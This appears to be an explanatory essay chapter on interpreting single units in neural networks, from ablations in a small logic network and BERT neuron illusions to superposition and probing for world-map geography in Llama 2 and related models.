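| A | Rises from west to east | Half the true coordinate | Almost exact | Fails |
| B | Rises from west to east | Half the true coordinate | Almost exact | Unchanged |

The two units differ only in the last column. Their response maps show what each one varies with under the conditions tested. The probe shows that the east coordinate is available, and the refitted probe shows that either unit alone is enough to recover it. Only disabling the units in the working network shows that the steering depends on A. The refitted probe corresponds to the test that Luo and colleagues ran, so their result is about redundancy and doesn't show whether the network uses a given unit.

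Pettersen and colleagues' model would allow a more specific test. The model estimates position by averaging its output units' centres, so silencing the units centred near the west wall should shift the estimate east when the animal is near that wall, and change it very little when the animal is on the far side of the arena. Silencing the same number of units at random shouldn't produce that pattern. If it did, a unit's centre wouldn't reliably predict what the unit contributes to the estimate.

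## Testing the meaning of single units: a logic network and BERT

Neuropsychologists can't disable parts of a human brain at will, so they have long drawn conclusions from accidental damage. They value evidence from a *double dissociation*, in which one patient does much worse on task A than on task B and a patient with a different injury shows the reverse. They usually conclude that the two tasks depend on separate parts of the brain.

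Researchers can run the same test on a network by removing its hidden units one at a time. In a small network trained on logic problems, a non-spatial task, the effects of removing units often matched what those units responded to. In the language model BERT, whose task is also non-spatial, units seemed to have clear meanings, but these changed from one dataset to the next.

### What damage reveals about a network

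In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) argued that the usual conclusion rests on a "locality" assumption, that the undamaged parts of the brain go on working as before. If the parts interact, damage to one can change what the others do. Farah discussed three impairments: a selective loss of knowledge about living things, difficulty in disengaging visual attention, and a loss of overt face recognition. For each, according to LibreTexts, she offered a distributed network that showed a similar deficit after local damage. A specific deficit therefore needn't mean that the damage destroyed a part dedicated to one function.

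Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, agreed that networks whose parts all interact can produce double dissociations. But interacting units can still specialize, and they pointed out that Farah's own models had some specialization built in. A neural network's representations are not necessarily distributed throughout, so researchers have to look at what its units do. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a commentary on Farah's article, had also accepted her case against locality, but not that representations must be distributed.

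However, specialization can be slight. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Damage to the few parts they don't share could still impair one task and spare the other.

### Removing units from a logic network

Medler and colleagues trained networks with three output units to classify short arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", by type and validity. The first sentence of each argument uses one of three connectives: "or", "not both … and" or "if … then". The standard training set has 576 arguments, 192 for each connective.

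The networks had nine hidden units. (LibreTexts gives the number as 16, but that was the number for another task in the same paper.) One network used value units, which have a peaked activation function, and another used the more common units with an S-shaped function. Medler and colleagues removed one hidden unit at a time by holding its activation at 0, then counted the errors. The table gives the results for the value-unit network.

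| Unit removed | Errors on "or" | Errors on "not both" | Errors on "if … then" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 96 | 0 | 96 | 192 |
| H2 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 144 |
| H3 | 66 | 59 | 67 | 192 |
| H4 | 67 | 0 | 69 | 136 |
| H5 | 0 | 0 | 192 | 192 |
| H6 | 0 | 192 | 0 | 192 |
| H7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H9 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 36 |

H5 and H6 form a double dissociation. Removing H5 makes the network fail on every "if … then" argument and no others, and removing H6 does the same for "not both" arguments. Natural labels for them would be "if … then unit" and "not both unit".

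The second label is right, but the first is incomplete. When Medler and colleagues examined the units' activations in the intact network, they found that H5 was tuned to "if … then" *and* "not both". Removing H5 doesn't reveal its response to "not both", presumably because the other units can handle those arguments without it. The "or" arguments have no dedicated unit, and removing any one of H1 to H4 causes 48 to 96 errors on them. Medler and colleagues describe the organization as closer to coarse coding than to strict modules.

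They also used the variance of each unit's activations to measure how local its role was. A unit with a clear role should be strongly active for some arguments and inactive for the rest, which gives a high variance. In the value-unit network, variance correlated strongly with the total number of errors after the unit was removed (R² = 0.81) and less strongly with the number of different kinds of error (R² = 0.58). In the S-shaped network, the R² values were 0.13 and 0.41, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Each correlation is based on nine units in one network.

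According to LibreTexts' summary of the result, the more local a unit was, the more profound and specific the deficit. The correlations support "profound" but not "specific", since units with higher variance caused more kinds of error. The evidence for specificity comes from individual units such as H6.

Holding units at 0 may also have produced part of the correlation. A unit whose activation is always close to 0 has almost no variance, and holding it at 0 changes almost nothing. This is common among value units. A unit whose activation is always 0.9 has no variance either, but holding it at 0 removes a constant signal that the output units rely on. This is more likely among S-shaped units, which might help explain why the correlation was weaker for them. Replacing a unit's activation with its average avoids the problem.

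The 16-unit networks instead had to copy eight bits from input to output, except that they had to flip the last three if the first four were all 0 or all 1. Medler and colleagues trained 20 such networks and removed single units from them. On average, 4.75 of the 16 removals did more harm to the exceptions, and 3.9 did more harm to the regular patterns. The rest affected both about equally or had no effect. In the one network they describe in detail, ten units encoded single input bits, three encoded the exceptions, and three had no interpretable role and did little harm when removed.

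### Bands of activation in value units

Value units are sometimes easy to interpret because their activations fall into bands. To find the bands, the researcher presents every training pattern and plots a hidden unit's activations along a line. The researcher then looks for what the patterns in each band share, such as an input that always has the same value or two inputs that always match.

Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, describes a logic network with ten hidden value units. One of them, unit 8, had three bands of 192 arguments each:

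| Mean activation | Connective |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | "Or" |
| 0.11 | "If … then" |
| 0.82 | "Not both … and" |

A list of the arguments that activate unit 8 most would contain only "not both" arguments. The label "not both unit" would be accurate but incomplete, because the unit also separates the other two connectives at the bottom of its range.

Unit 8 was unusually easy to interpret. The 456 arguments, out of 576, that produced an activation near 0 in Berkeley's unit 3 shared no definite feature, and each of the unit's other bands combined several properties. *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (Dawson and Medler, 1996) describes a similar complication in a network trained to sort 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms into edible and inedible. One band of high activation in a hidden unit contained edible mushrooms that smelled of almond or anise and inedible ones with a foul or musty smell. The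 network distinguished them by combining this unit with another.

Bands can also form a coarse code. Piercey and Dawson trained a network with six hidden value units to answer questions about six family trees of the same shape, such as "Who is Victoria's father?" Two units identified the family. One band of a third unit contained only questions about the parents of the woman in Victoria's place in the tree, and one band of a fourth contained every question with a male answer. The two bands overlapped only in questions about her father, much as two circles on a plane overlap in a small region.

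Dawson and Medler note that bands like these aren't typical of units with S-shaped activation functions. But the task matters too. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, reports that memory networks with S-shaped units learned distributed codes when they had to recall one item at a time and local codes when they had to recall sequences. He attributes this to the difficulty of keeping several distributed patterns apart when they are active together, a problem similar to that of two dots on a plane.

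### One BERT neuron and three apparent concepts

Researchers can list every possible input to a logic network, but they have to choose which sentences to show a language model. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this choice can determine what a unit appears to mean.

They gave BERT, a language model from 2018, 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of 768 units in the last layer, at a marker that stands for the whole sentence. They call these units neurons, though the units aren't the neurons of a feed-forward layer.

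The sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a clear label within each dataset, but the labels had nothing in common. The top Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took objects out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron. Others contained those that scored highest on a *random direction*, a randomly weighted sum of all 768 activations. The rest contained random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-scoring or random.

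| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number annotated | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest score on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators rarely found patterns in random sentences, so the patterns are not just imagined. But they found patterns no more often for neurons than for random directions. In this layer, a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning. Each annotated neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

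Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the datasets occupy different regions of activation space, and a linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Second, sentences with similar activations tend to have similar meanings, so the sentences at the far end of any direction may resemble one another. Similarly, the ten Canadian cities farthest to the southeast are mostly near one another, and so are the ten in Brazil, but the two groups share no concept beyond their position on that axis. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there. One found patterns in 56% of the sets, while another found more than one pattern per set on average.

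The evidence for the second explanation is weaker than the researchers suggest. They measured how closely the similarities among a direction's top sentences matched the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically clear, but such low scores are weak evidence that local similarity is the *main* source of the patterns.

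Unusual sentences also appeared disproportionately often in the lists. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out this 1%, and when they left out the farthest 10%.

Some meanings held across datasets. For each neuron and each of 915 common words, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose. Within a single dataset, this happened 23–30% of the time, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. For about 1.6% of the neuron–word pairs, or roughly 11,000, the word's frequency changed steadily in the same direction in all four datasets, where chance would produce almost none. The units therefore carry some consistent information, but examining their ten strongest responses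 is a poor way to find it.

### How two units can hold five features

A unit may also seem to have several meanings because the network uses it for several things. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022, Transformer Circuits Thread) investigates why networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron, using networks small enough to understand completely.

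Their networks had to squeeze a list of features through a smaller number of hidden units and then reconstruct it. If the features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. If the features were rarely active, the networks stored more features than they had units. One solution placed five features in two units, with their directions spaced evenly like the corners of a pentagon. With invented labels for the features, the activations look like this:

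| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Dates | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Cooking | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Chemistry | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Football | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read a feature back, an output unit uses that feature's row as its weights, subtracts 0.31 and sets any negative result to 0. If only "dates" is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. The outputs for its neighbours, "songs" and "cooking", are 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, and the other two are negative before the network sets them to 0. The network can therefore recover each of the five features, as long as only one is active at a time.

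If "songs" and "cooking" are active together, the hidden activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59. The network then recovers neither feature and outputs 0.31 for "dates". The arrangement is useful only when such combinations are rare. They are fairly rare in language, which covers an enormous number of subjects but very few in any one sentence. It would be surprising if language models didn't make some use of superposition.

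Unit 1 would look like a song unit in a dataset about music, and like a unit for dates and football in a dataset with no songs. This could produce the BERT illusion, although Bolukbasi and colleagues didn't test for superposition directly. The pentagon could also sit at any angle to the two units' axes, like the grid map turned by 45 degrees, so those axes have no special status in this small network.

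### Small circuits made of neurons

Each neuron in a feed-forward (MLP) layer, by contrast, applies a nonlinear function to its own summed input, which distinguishes its axis from an arbitrary direction. The layer's outputs are weighted sums of these neurons, with no further function applied to each output separately. BERT's final activations resemble these outputs more than MLP neurons, so the study of BERT doesn't settle whether MLP neurons are readable.

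Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many MLP neurons a model needs for a simple grammatical task. The researchers, from Transluce and Stanford, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones working and set all the others to their average activations. The attention layers still ran. The score for a set of neurons, C, is its *faithfulness*:

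faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average preference for the correct verb, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means the chosen neurons preserve the whole preference. The researchers also removed the chosen neurons and left the rest working, which should bring the score to 0 if the chosen neurons include all the ones that matter.

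About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons came close to both ideals on held-out sentences, with a neuron counted separately at each position in a sentence. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than those built from neurons, as one would expect if the neurons' axes are special and the outputs' axes aren't.

Many researchers had assumed that individual neurons mixed too many concepts to be useful units in a circuit, so they used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons could be as small as circuits of these features when they ranked the neurons with a better method.

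The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have simple meanings. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the researchers' method found 257 important neurons in a chat version of the model. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, written by another language model, and sorted them into six groups. The "Dallas" group contains one neuron that responds mainly to Houston and another that responds to various places in Texas. Even in this selected set, the representation of Dallas seems to depend partly on broad, overlapping responses.

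The groups still had predictable effects. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, all but "state", changing the group altered the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Changing the strength of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence for the neuron's role in these questions, but it doesn't show what the neuron does on other inputs.

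Another approach is to train models so that their neurons are easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) attributes the difficulty of interpreting ordinary models to their dense connections. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains models with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then looks for the circuit behind each of several simple tasks. This work shows that training can make neurons easier to interpret, but it is weaker evidence about neurons in models trained in the usual way.

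### How to check a unit's label

Suppose a researcher thinks that a neuron represents songs, or that it is sensitive to geography. The researcher should first write the label as a prediction about which inputs will activate the neuron and which won't, and then test it in four ways.

1. *Look at the full range of responses.* Sample sentences from every level of activation, including the lowest, and have someone who can't see the activations mark which ones mention songs. If most of the sentences at middling levels are about dates, the label is too narrow. If many sentences about songs barely activate the neuron, the label is too broad.
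2. *Use several datasets.* They should include texts in which songs are rare. If the neuron is just as active there, the researcher needs to find out what else activates it.
3. *Remove the neuron from the working model.* Replace its activation with its average and check for the predicted errors. Then check that other tasks are unaffected. If nothing changes, other neurons may be doing the same job, so the researcher should also try removing groups of neurons.
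4. *Compare it with random directions.* Put random directions from the same layer through the first two checks, and compare the effect of removal with that of removing other neurons that vary about as much. If the neuron is no different from 19 random directions, it still has a one in 20 chance of scoring best.

Interventions on directions need extra care. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce the expected output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the researchers trained and evaluated their interventions. Removing a single neuron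 avoids having to choose a direction, but it can still push the model into an unusual state.

The checks can give different results. In the logic network, H5 would pass the removal test as an "if … then" unit but fail the first test, because it also responds to "not both". An accurate description would have to say that H5 responds to two connectives and that the network depends on it for one of them.

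## Place names in Llama 2: a world map and its neurons

The grid and Alberta networks learned from explicitly spatial data, such as lists of neighbours or tables of bearings, whereas a language model learns only to predict the next piece of text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether a linear probe can decode a place's coordinates from the activations its name produces. They used Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six smaller models from the Pythia family, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

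### From a name to coordinates

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three sets of places, with 39,585 from around the world, 29,997 from the contiguous United States and 19,838 from New York City. The world set contains towns, natural features and structures whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years, so it leans towards the English-speaking world.

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a list of activations, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. In Llama 2 the list has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token of a name can reflect the whole name. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore recorded the activations at that token. About a quarter of the entries ended with a state or province, as in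 "Dallas County, Iowa", so the researchers rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" to avoid probing a token that named the state.

They fitted a ridge probe at every layer to predict latitude and longitude. The table gives R² on held-out places for the probe at the layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
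| United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

The largest model's activations predict the locations of places in the world fairly well (R² of 0.911), but those of places in New York quite badly (R² of 0.359). The typical error is about 30% of the spread of the places for the world and about 80% for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected the poor New York result because many of the New York entries are obscure.

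Accuracy rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The Llama models did much better than the Pythia models, perhaps because their training text was nearly seven times as long. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference. It raised the 70B model's score for the world to 0.926 but lowered its score for New York to 0.312.

Relevant changes to the prompt also had little effect. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name barely altered the score, which suggests that the model retrieves a place's location whether or not the prompt mentions it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score considerably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it by less.

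### A layout or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could score highly even if the model contained no map. Suppose the activations contain a separate direction for each country and no other geography. The probe can assign each direction the average coordinates of its country, placing every city at its country's centre. The layout of the countries would be in the probe, much as in the earlier example of a network with one unit per city.

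*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) calculated that, on the same places, guessing the average position of each place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than any of the Llama 2 probes. A score of 0.9 on randomly held-out places is therefore no evidence of a layout beyond country membership. The score also barely reflects the layout inside countries, which accounts for only 3–4% of the variance.

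A harder test is to leave a whole country out of the fit. Gurnee and Tegmark scored this with a *proximity error*, the share of other places that the probe puts closer to a place's true location than it puts the place itself. Random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the results were:

| Places | Held-out block | Error with the block in the fit | Error with the block left out |
|---|---|---|---|
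| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model represents relative position and that the probe memorizes the conversion to latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same result. With Portugal left out, for instance, features for "Iberia" and "Europe" would still point the probe towards southwestern Europe. When they left out a whole type of place, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the probe doesn't depend on separate codes for cities and lakes.

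Barenholtz went further and left out whole continents. The probes then did worse than guessing the average position. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 152 degrees.

If the activations changed steadily across the globe along one direction for latitude and another for longitude, a probe fitted to four continents should extend to the fifth. Its failure to do so is good evidence against such a code, but not against a coarse code, under which the probe would also fail. Units with receptive fields in the Americas would hardly be active for the other continents, so fitting the probe to those continents could not set the weights of these units reliably. An unseen country is easier because it shares some units with broad receptive fields with its neighbours.

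A coarse map and a hierarchy of regional labels may not be sharply distinct either, since overlapping regions of several sizes are a coarse code. Gurnee and Tegmark similarly suspect that the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods, but they didn't test this.

To measure the layout within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated what was left. For Llama-2-7B the correlations were only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. In another experiment, he removed everything in the activations that a linear function of the country label could predict, then fitted a new probe. The overall R² necessarily fell to almost nothing, but the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. A probe for the whole world uses its weights mainly to separate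 countries, because that removes the largest errors. The activations therefore contain more local layout than such a probe reveals. The score of 0.80 for places in the United States also suggests this, although that probe could be mainly separating states.

### Finding neurons from the probe

A probe is something the researcher adds. Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons in the MLP layers that do a similar job. Each neuron has a list of input weights, one for each number in the residual stream, and a list of output weights by which it adds its result back. They compared both lists with the probe's weights by cosine similarity,

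cos(u, w) = u·w / (‖u‖‖w‖),

where u is a neuron's list of weights and w is the probe's. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

With so many neurons, some will match by chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Llama-2-7B has about 352,000 neurons with two lists each, and if the lists were random, the best match among them would be around 0.08. A neuron well above that level is unlikely to match by chance, but the threshold is rough because real weights aren't spread evenly over all directions.

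Gurnee and Tegmark projected each place's activations onto the weights of the best-matching neurons and plotted the results against the true coordinates. These "space neurons" were highly sensitive to the locations of towns, natural features and structures.

The projection is a direct counterpart of a city's weight in the Alberta networks. If hᵢ is the list of activations for place i, the neuron receives

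wᵢ = u·hᵢ (plus a constant, if it has one),

and a researcher can map these numbers and fit a preferred direction or a preferred position to them, exactly as before, although wᵢ now varies with the layer and the text before the name.

The difference is larger for names that span several tokens. Barenholtz found that 97% of the place names span more than one token in Pythia's vocabulary, with a median of three. Before Llama-2-7B's first layer, the last token alone gives an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude, and averaging over all of a name's tokens gives 0.53 and 0.60. Deeper in the model, both scores reach 0.88. Much of the map's accuracy therefore comes from processing the tokens together, and no one could recover it from the weights attached to a name.

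The search also has a blind spot. Neurons that resemble a latitude or longitude probe are ones whose input rises across the whole map, as in the directional pattern from Alberta. A neuron with a receptive field around Spain would be nearly useless as a probe for either coordinate, so the search would pass over it. If the code is coarse, most of its neurons could be of this kind. (Neurons may also respond to unrelated subjects because of superposition, which makes them harder to recognize as spatial.)

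### What the space neurons do

To see whether the model uses these neurons, Gurnee and Tegmark set two of them to 0 in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles. They listed the ten points in the text where zeroing each neuron most worsened the prediction of the next token.

For neuron 7573 in layer 20, all ten cases were about climate. In seven of them, the next token was a code from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. In the worst case, the model's loss rose by 2.1, so the probability it gave to the correct code fell to about an eighth of its former value. For neuron 7423 in the same layer, all ten cases were about Europe. In five of them, the next word was "Europe", as in a sentence about one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

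These lists are consistent with the label "space neuron" and suggest a more specific role for the first neuron. Climate depends heavily on latitude, so this neuron could supply latitude to whatever part of the model predicts climate codes. It could equally be a tropical climate neuron that correlates with latitude. A list of the ten worst cases can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that BERT's top ten sentences were a poor guide to its units. Gurnee and Tegmark also don't compare these results with the effects of removing other neurons.

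They did run the more specific kind of test on a neuron that tracks *time*, whose input correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activation at a range of values while the model completed a sentence saying that a famous work was written in "19…", and included nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing the time neuron's activation changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried. The equivalent test for space would be to raise the latitude neuron's activation and check whether the climate codes change from tropical to temperate.

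Gurnee and Tegmark treat the supervised probe as an approximate upper bound on how far the model represents location, and the single neuron as a lower bound, because the neuron's weights come only from next-token training. This is sensible, but both bounds are loose. The probe can overstate the layout by supplying the geometry of countries itself, and it can also understate the layout, as the within-country correlations showed. The neuron can greatly understate the layout if the code is coarse. Although the neuron was not trained on coordinates, the researchers used them to select it from hundreds of thousands.

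### Geography from the company words keep

Places that are close together tend to appear together in text. Louwerse and Zwaan showed in 2009 that latent semantic analysis, which compares words by the texts they occur in, can recover the relative locations of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that such studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

Barenholtz answered by testing word statistics on Gurnee and Tegmark's places. He used *static word embeddings*, in which each word has one fixed list of 300 numbers that summarizes the words it occurs with. He averaged the lists for the words in each name, so no network processed the name, and fitted the usual probe. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59. He also used static embeddings for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places with the same name, such as the different Londons. The next table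 compares the methods on the 5,984 held-out places that have an article embedding.

| Source of the activations | R² (latitude, longitude) | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07, 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25, 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 0.21, 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.24 | 758 km |

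Some of the clues in the word vectors have little to do with maps. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to words such as "ucla" and "purdue". Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy can't distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words, though he doesn't claim that language models lack a map.

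I would put more weight than he does on the last column.

The article vectors have the same R² as Pythia but twice the median error. R² depends on squared errors, so Pythia must place most names fairly accurately and a few very badly, whereas the article vectors give a less precise map throughout.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why text statistics produce maps. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that names i and j appear in the same short stretch of text, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the separate names. Their central assumption is that

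Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼC(dᵢⱼ),

where C is a function of the distance dᵢⱼ between the places and nothing else. Word-embedding models approximately learn the main eigenvectors of a matrix with entries log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's size. That is the last step of classical MDS, with co-occurrence taking the place of the matrix B. In effect, text supplies a table of closeness and training turns it into a layout.

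If the places are evenly spaced on a loop or a grid that wraps around, the eigenvectors are waves. When slow waves have the largest eigenvalues, the first components vary gradually across the whole map and later ones add finer detail. A linear probe recovers a coordinate by adding up the waves. For a position x that runs from −1 to 1 around a loop,

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

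The first sine accounts for 6/π², or 61%, of the variance in x, the first three together for 83%, and the first five for 89%. So a probe can reach a high R² even though no component rises steadily with position. By Karkada and colleagues' formula, halving the squared error on a two-dimensional map takes about four times as many components.

They compared this prediction with the 48 contiguous US states. The main components of word embeddings, text embeddings and a language model's activations all varied slowly across the country, much as the theory predicts. The match is qualitative, partly because the states are unevenly spaced. Another limitation is that the theory describes word embeddings, which don't adapt to context as language models do. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics from distances to other symmetries, such as those among musical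 chords.

The geometry can persist even if the names never occur together. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months, the months still formed a circle, because the use of words like "ski" also depends on the season. They argue that geography works similarly, but they ran this experiment only on months.

A model that learns only word statistics can therefore still form a map, just as the grid network formed a layout from nothing but lists of neighbours. The co-occurrence results undermine a different inference, that successful decoding shows knowledge beyond associations in text.

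### Moving a city inside the model

A map learned from word statistics can still affect what the model writes. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested this in two older models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). Their probes decoded the coordinates of cities in 100 countries. Nonlinear probes did consistently better than linear ones, unlike in Llama 2.

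They then used the probe to change a city's activations. At each step, they moved the activations in the direction that most reduced the probe's error, or in the opposite direction, and passed the result through the rest of the model.

In the first experiment, a separate classifier used the model's last layer to predict the city's country. Reducing the probe's error made the classifier more accurate, increasing it made the classifier less accurate, and random noise had no effect. When Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell. An intervention should test specific predictions like this one. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, and the researchers had added the classifier themselves, so it may not rely on the same information as the model's own predictions.

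The second experiment tested the word GPT-Neo predicted after a prompt such as "Paris is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.0018, but eighty steps away lowered it by about 0.5, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best performance, so better coordinates couldn't help much, while worse ones removed information needed for the task.

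The asymmetry has a less interesting possible explanation. With a linear probe and squared error, one of the combinations Chen and colleagues used, each step multiplies the remaining error by a constant. If a step towards the target multiplies it by 0.9, a step away multiplies it by 1.1. After 80 steps, an error of one degree becomes 0.0002 degrees in one direction and about 2,000 degrees in the other, far beyond any valid latitude or longitude. Activations that extreme might disrupt any prediction. Chen and colleagues describe no random changes of the same size for this task, so we can learn little about geography from the collapse. The gain is statistically reliable and in the right direction, but very small.

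De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) tried another kind of intervention on Gemma 2 2B in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*. They gave the model sentences that placed one of 249 British towns a stated distance "from the city of", then replaced some activations with those from a sentence that used "near" instead. They measured how much closer this brought the model's predictions to those for the "near" sentence.

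The replacement had a strong effect in the early layers at the end of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". The effect was weaker and more diffuse at "miles from". De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary and attribute the strong effect to disrupted processing of the number. The experiment is therefore more about how the model handles stated distances than about whether it uses a map of Britain.

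### Spatial features in newer models

Finding neurons with local receptive fields requires a search that doesn't assume a direction across the map. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) offer one in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They recorded activations from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for place names in a public gazetteer and applied sparse autoencoders to the activations. Their abstract describes features with spatial patterns related to the places' locations.

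Their test was *spatial autocorrelation*, which measures whether nearby places have similar values. A standard version is Moran's I:

I = (n/S) × Σvᵢⱼ(aᵢ − ā)(aⱼ − ā) / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is a feature's activation for place i, ā is the average over all n places, vᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, and S is the sum of all the vᵢⱼ. Suppose six towns lie in a row. A feature with activations 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 has a receptive field in the middle, and one with activations 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 has none. Neither correlates with position along the row, so a search for a preferred direction would reject both. But I is 0.2 for the first and −0.7 for the second. Spatial autocorrelation can therefore find the broad local fields that a coarse code would use, but it would also pick out features for a language or a climate.

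*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents. A PCA plot of 3,552 cities with their countries and continents separates cities from countries, which reflects the type of place rather than its location. Gurnee and Tegmark had also found that the first few principal components in Llama 2 mostly separated types of place.

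Longitudes 180° east and 180° west are the same line, but an ordinary probe treats them as opposite ends of the map. Chen and colleagues fitted some probes to distances on the globe instead, and the resulting maps separated countries more clearly. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) directly examines whether embeddings capture that longitude wraps around, but its method doesn't yield precise coordinates.

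Text also seems to help models that process images. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes decoded locations much better from models trained on images and text than from models trained on images alone, and a difference remained when the probes were nonlinear.

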